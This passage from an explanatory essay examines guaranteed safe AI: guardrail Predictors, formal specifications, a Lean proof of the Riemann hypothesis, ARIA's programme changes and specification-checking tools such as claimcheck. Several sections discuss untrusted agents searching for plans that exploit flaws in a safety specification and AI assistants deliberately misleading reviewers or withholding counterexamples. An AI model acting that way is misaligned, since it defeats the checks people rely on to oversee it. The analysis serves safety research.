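Here even an unlikely reading can block a dangerous answer, but this works less well when H is already fairly likely. If the chance of H is 20% without the answer and 40% with it on the broad reading, giving that reading a 30% weight produces an increase of only 0.34, and the system releases the answer. The guardrail averages over the readings, whereas the 2024 method acts on the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

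The comparison with withholding is another version of the "do nothing" baseline and has the same weakness when doing nothing is dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume withholding is the cautious choice and say other cases need separate analysis.

### Why the definition need not be perfect

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do not claim to know which harmful event, H, people should choose. They write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". Critics of formal verification say something similar about specifications. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add that H does not need to be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis.

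The Predictor is not supposed to optimise against H. Training rewards it only for matching the posterior on fixed data, not for what happens after it answers, so training gives it no incentive to search for harmful answers that H fails to describe. H does help determine which questions the training must cover for the estimates of harm to be accurate. In the earlier best-of-100 example, a rare flaw became a common failure only because the system searched for the highest score. If the Predictor does not search, flaws in H should do much less damage.

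This reply is good if the system only answers questions, but much weaker if the guardrail screens plans from another AI that searches for them. An agent that proposes 100 plans and carries out the best one that passes tends to select plans that exploit errors in H, as it would with any other specification. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude the safety of such agents from their argument. The 2024 paper lists a related open problem of how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the system that estimates risk. A perfect definition would matter most in this case, because guaranteed safe AI is meant to check plans from powerful, untrusted systems.

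### The assumptions that carry the weight

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of H by more than a set amount even with the guardrail in place:

Pr(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups the possible Predictors before training by how far their estimates are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. The inequality follows easily from these definitions, so the safety argument depends on whether R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

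To explain why R should be tiny, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

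A single misunderstood word could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If the Predictor does not count growing emotional dependence as "severe mental-health harm", it may approve every step towards that dependence. If one Predictor in 100 had this misunderstanding and was dangerous as a result, R would be at least 1%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would clash with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence in the training data. They also assume that the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data justify doing so. The paper argues for this assumption informally but does not prove it, though researchers could test it with paraphrases and translations.

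The theorem also depends on the posterior, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of H. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, a harmful system can count as safe. The guardrail checks each answer separately, so small increases in risk can add up, as they can with the stepwise baseline. If each answer adds 0.01 and the effects accumulate, 1,000 answers could raise the chance of H from one in a million to about 2%, even though each increase is far below a threshold of 0.5. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat total risk as a separate condition that developers must check or assume, and they mention a risk budget as one possible remedy.

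If these assumptions hold, the approach narrows the specification gap. People could name a hazard in a sentence, and the Predictor would supply much of the detail that a logical formula would have to spell out. But they would still have to think of the hazard and decide how much of it is too much. In another of the paper's examples, someone has to decide what concentration of resources in one actor's hands counts as dangerous. The method also requires H to be a statement that is either true or false, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say their system has no guarantee of converging to the moral truth. The system could estimate how likely a power cut is to kill more than ten people, but if H referred to "an unfair power cut", people would first have to settle what they meant by "unfair".

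## Whether a written specification is easier to get right

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can accept that people must settle the meaning of words like "unfair" and still defend written specifications. In their view, moving a problem is progress if the new problem is smaller and easier to inspect. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* compares formal specifications with the "constitutions", or lists of principles in ordinary language, that some companies use to train AI models. Anyone can read a constitution, but nobody can tell exactly how it will affect the model's behaviour. A formal specification comes with a proof that the system obeys it in the world model. If readers find that the specification permits a bad outcome, they know the proof does not rule it out, and they can ask for a change before anyone uses the system.

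The post accepts that this does not close the specification gap. The benefits depend on how much people have to read and whether they can recognise a mistake.

### A short statement with a very long proof

Mathematics is the most favourable example. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 85,000 hours, or more than 40 working years, to read it.

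Nobody had to do that to establish that the proof was correct. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after checking four things. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

1. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib and agreed that it was right.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
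3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof.

Only the first check required people to judge what the statement meant. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a version of about 76,000 lines. It is more than 200 times shorter, but readers have the same amount to check. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, they need to read about twenty lines of statements and axioms. They also rely on Mathlib's definitions and the proof checker.

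The proof checker matters because AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

### How a one-line statement can go wrong

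In words, Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. If the author had forgotten to exclude the negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

The condition s ≠ 1 is less obvious. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's version gives about −0.977. The statement came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Loeffler left out this condition when he first announced the statement, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the value at 1 had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The omission was harmless because the value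 is not 0, but experts had to look at the definition of ζ to find that out.

Other theorems take much longer to state. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The company Axiom published a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly outside Mathlib. An expert reading 200 lines an hour could get through them in 28 hours, but the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

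The blogger's best evidence that this statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in stating a theorem often makes it false, and a false statement has no proof. For example, someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3" and forget to exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version can't be proved.

But a mistake can also make a statement easier to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that it had passed the checker could easily assume it did.

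Omissions from a safety specification are usually of this second kind. If the author forgets a hazard, the system has one fewer rule to satisfy, so the proof becomes easier. A successful proof therefore isn't evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

### What changes when the statement is about harm

ARIA's 2024 formula for harm is also a single line, but the world model defines "harmed" and "doing nothing", so anyone checking the formula has to check those parts of the model too. The terms in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, come from a library that experts have reviewed for years. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms and nothing about the physical world.

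Mathematicians also agreed on what the hypothesis meant long before anyone wrote it in Lean, so they could compare the formal version with that meaning. People have no comparable agreement about what counts as harm, and a search for high-scoring plans can exploit even a small mistake in a safety specification.

The advocates' reply is therefore strong when the specification is a power line's load limit, which is much closer to the mathematical example, but much weaker when the specification is "do no harm".

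### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now puts more of its effort into helping people write and check specifications. When it began in 2024, it planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would verify each output first.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that ARIA had cancelled the next phase of the specialised AI work because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the May 2026 thesis, his successor, Nora Ammann, reported that ARIA had moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become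 less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

Dalrymple also explained the new focus on cybersecurity by saying that feedback comes much faster in information technology and that the programme needed to have an effect sooner. Critics could take the change as an admission that nobody can specify safety in the physical world, but ARIA did not give that as a reason. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, but the programme's first results will reveal little about whether people can specify harm outside software.

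Ammann agrees with the critics that much of the remaining difficulty lies in the specifications and the assumptions around them. As AI takes over more of the proving, she writes, "the trust base" (whatever people have to accept without a proof) "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people express what they want, including knowledge that is tacit or divided among several people. It is also funding tools that search a specification for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

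### Counterexamples and disagreements

A counterexample to a specification is a behaviour that it permits but people would reject. Suppose a clinic requires its booking system to give every patient an appointment within 14 days. An AI assistant could look for unusual schedules that satisfy this rule and find one that sends a patient to a town 200 kilometres away at 3 a.m. The staff would see at once that this is unacceptable and add rules about opening hours and distance, which they might never have thought to write without the example.

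For programs with known correct answers, a computer can do much of this work by testing a specification on right and wrong answers, as Misu and colleagues did. *Intent Formalization*, a research agenda from March 2026, describes a version that needs only a few example inputs and outputs and makes the wrong answers by altering the right ones. For example, if the task is to find the elements that two lists share, the right answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] is [2, 3].

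For this task, the GPT-4 specification that experts had rated "strong" requires every element of the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats. It correctly rejects [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3], but it wrongly accepts [2] and the empty list. If the first requirement is changed to say that an element appears in the output *if and only if* it appears in both lists, the specification rejects all four.

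A second method uses inputs for which two candidate specifications give different results. A request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs twice, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The tool writes both versions as specifications, finds such an input, and asks the user which result is right. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough to choose among 1,024.

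TiCoder, a system described in *Intent Formalization*, does something similar with candidate programs instead of specifications. It looks for inputs on which the programs give different outputs, then asks the user whether a particular output is right. In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

This method can't find a mistake that all the candidates share. One candidate for a grid controller might forbid any power cut to a hospital, while another allows cuts of up to ten minutes. The tool would prompt the user about a five-minute cut because the candidates disagree on it. If neither candidate mentions patients who use ventilators at home, the tool would never prompt the user about them.

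### Translating a specification back into English

The third method, claimcheck, compares a specification with the written request behind it. Amster and colleagues published it in October 2026. One AI model reads the specification, but not the request, and describes in plain English what the specification guarantees. A second model, the judge, compares this description with the request without seeing the specification.

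In one example, the request is to remove the first element of a list. The specification looks plausible, but one wrong index makes it remove the last element instead. The first model writes that the result contains "all elements except the last one", and the judge reports the mismatch. The first model is not given the request because it might then describe the specification as doing what was requested, even though it doesn't.

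Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in four languages. The Dafny pairs came from textbook programs, and the Lean, Isabelle and Rocq pairs from problems in a mathematics competition. Only some of the formal texts matched their requests. In about a third of the pairs, the researchers had reworded the formal text without changing its meaning, so that a judge could not succeed merely by noticing an edit. All 182 mismatched Dafny specifications still passed verification.

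Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of matching pairs that the method accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs that it caught. In the "single question" method, one model reads both texts and judges whether they agree. The "question with hints" adds a list of harmless rewordings and common errors.

| Language | Single question | Question with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
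| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |

When the researchers let the first model see the request, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, which supports their reason for hiding it.

On the Lean pairs, the question with hints caught 95.9% of the mismatches, while claimcheck caught 88.4% but raised far fewer false alarms. The averages don't show this trade-off, which matters because missing a flaw in a safety specification is usually worse than raising a false alarm. On Dafny, claimcheck raised fewer false alarms and also caught more of the mismatches (94.5%). Even at that rate, it would catch every flaw in a specification with 20 flaws only about 32% of the time, assuming it catches each one independently.

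The advantage may also disappear as models improve. With the strongest judge, a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the specification scored within about a point of the question with hints. All the formal texts were single contracts or theorem statements, so the results do not show how well the method would work on long specifications.

A more basic limit is that claimcheck compares the specification with what somebody wrote down. If neither a utility's written request nor the specification mentions home ventilators, the two match. Someone still has to ask people what they left out. *Intent Formalization* lists seven open problems, including how to choose the questions most worth asking, how to update a specification when software changes, and what a specification should look like for programs that respond to outside events.

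### When reviewers miss the same flaw

Extra reviewers add little protection if they tend to make the same mistakes, just as a specification adds little if it copies the program's errors. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. Among the larger and more accurate models, errors were highly correlated even across companies. People with similar training can share blind spots too, so a nurse or a home patient may notice a problem with a power-cut rule that five grid engineers would miss.

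AI assistants might also mislead the people they help, by accident or deliberately. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore opposes fully automating the writing of world models. It recommends narrow AI systems that make suggestions to human experts, who should still be able to read the result. Ammann likewise lists as an open question how much help the programme can safely take from AI agents without trusting them blindly.

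Some kinds of help require less trust than others. If an assistant proposes a counterexample, a verifier can confirm that the specification permits it and a person can decide whether it is acceptable, so a dishonest assistant could not easily fake one. It could still withhold the counterexamples that matter most, so people should not take its failure to report any as evidence that none exist. An English summary of a specification is riskier, because a reader who doesn't know the formal language can't tell whether the summary is accurate. Tan cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not.

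Careful human attention is also scarce. Dozens of people helped check the Riemann proof within a day because it settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The papers that OpenAI released in October received much less attention, and by mid-November nobody had systematically carried out the blog's four checks on many of them. A specification for a warehouse robot would attract even less interest. Companies could share the work of checking by using common specifications, since many robots could use the same rule about keeping away from people, but a flaw in that rule would affect every robot that used it.

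Length makes all these problems worse. A specification for a hospital network might need 2,000 rules, which form almost two million pairs that could conflict. Software can find logical contradictions among them, but people have to decide which rule should take priority. Sometimes one general rule can replace many detailed ones. According to *Intent Formalization*, a single well-chosen property of a whole software module can replace hundreds of specifications for its individual functions. For a bank, the property might be that transfers between accounts never change the total amount of money. A similar rule for a hospital is harder to find, because patients' needs differ in ways that a total can't capture.

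People who review a trained model's behaviour face these difficulties too, but a written specification gives reviewers a fixed text to criticise, and each correction applies to every later proof. This helps less when the text is so long, or depends on so much of the world model, that few people can understand it.

### Whose intent the specification records

A specification can record one group's wishes perfectly and still be wrong for other people. A utility might write one that matches its managers' intent exactly and lets the controller cut off poorer districts first. Residents of those districts would not consider the system safe, even with a proof that it meets the specification.

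*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that formal specifications have an advantage here because the public can debate them, whereas companies often keep the instructions they give to AI models secret. But the public can only debate a formal specification if it is published, and a company could keep it secret too. Cryptographic methods could even let the company prove that a system obeys a rule without revealing private details.

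ARIA is interested in public deliberation over acceptable risk and in mathematical bargaining methods that combine people's preferences, including when those preferences are only partly known. Ammann wants specifications to come close to what the affected public would endorse after reflection.

The method used to combine people's preferences can determine the result. Suppose a town has to set a limit on power cuts. Sixty of its 100 residents would accept four hours a year in return for lower bills. The other 40, some of whom rely on medical equipment, would accept only ten minutes. A majority vote sets the limit at four hours, and averaging everyone's preferred limits gives about two and a half. Requiring a limit that everyone can accept gives ten minutes, with higher bills for all. A verifier could check a controller against any of these limits, but the town has to choose one.

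Besides adding up preferences, deliberation can expose a hazard missing from the specification. If residents meet before they vote, the majority may learn that some of their neighbours depend on ventilators. They might then agree to buy batteries for those households and accept the four-hour limit for everyone else.

But deliberation takes time, while a company may want to change its specification every week. Deliberation also tends to leave out people who can't attend, people in other countries and people not yet born, though an AI system may affect all of them. On the largest questions, agreement may not come in time, as ARIA itself concluded about international support for gatekeepers.

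Even when people agree on a rule, someone still has to translate it into a formal one. The residents may all vote for a rule that "medically vulnerable people must not lose power", but an engineer then has to decide whether it covers someone who keeps insulin in a refrigerator. Claimcheck could confirm that the formal rule matches the sentence the residents approved, but some of them may have been thinking only of people on ventilators when they voted.
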